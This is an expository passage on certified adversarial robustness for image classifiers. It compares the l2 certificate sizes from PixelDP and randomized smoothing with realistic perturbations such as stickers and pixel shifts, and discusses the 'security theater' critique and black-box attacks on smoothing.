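PixelDP's motivating example, a sticker on a stop sign, is larger than the certified sizes achieved so far. Suppose the sticker covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 224-by-224 colour image and changes each pixel's three colour values by 0.5. Its ℓ2 size is √1,200 × 0.5 ≈ 17, while the ImageNet results in the earlier sections go up to only 3. A person would hardly notice the whole picture shifting by one pixel, but if neighbouring values typically differ by 0.05, the shift has an ℓ2 size of about 0.05 × √150,528 ≈ 19.

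*Position* lists rotation and shifting among the attacks that the usual norms are unlikely to cover, and adds that current certified sizes are often too small to rule out even imperceptible perturbations. A certified size of 2 also means little unless you know the data, since there may be many other clean images within that distance or none. The two-region inequality provides some of this context. If the nearest image with a different label is 8 away, the certified sizes of the two images can't add up to more than 8.

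The larger risk described in the paper is in how people will use certificates. A company that believes its model is "certifiably robust" may stop looking for other weaknesses, which the paper calls "security theater". The paper includes no study of users who made that mistake, so the risk is plausible but unmeasured.

Defenders of norm-bounded certificates can reply that a partial guarantee is better than none, and *Position* concedes this. A certificate permanently rules out one family of attacks, including those nobody has invented yet, and a defence against stickers or rotations can be added to it. The size may also indicate how much an attacker has to change and how visible the change will be, but *Position* contradicts itself on this point. Its introduction denies that a certificate measures the effort an attack needs, while its technical background calls the size a reliable proxy for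 both the attacker's effort and the visibility of the attack.

The examples above suggest that the norm is a useful proxy for visibility only when comparing changes of the same kind. Among perturbations that look like faint noise, a larger norm generally means a more visible change. But a one-pixel shift has a far larger norm than faint noise and is perhaps just as hard to see.

A certificate can also use a measure other than pixel distance. The proof needs noise that covers the attacker's options and some measure of how far the attacker can go. In the questionnaire example, that measure was the number of changed answers. Verifiers can already certify a network over a range of rotation angles, and Dimitrov and colleagues use such a verifier to build their regions. But each new certificate still covers only the changes its designer thought of.

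*Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2022) tested smoothing against black-box attacks, in which the attacker can submit images and see the answers but can't inspect the network. It found a major mismatch between the settings that give high certified robustness and those that stop these attacks while preserving accuracy. The theorem still rules out every label change within the certified size, but someone who chooses the noise scale only to maximise certified sizes may end up with a worse defence against the attacks they face.
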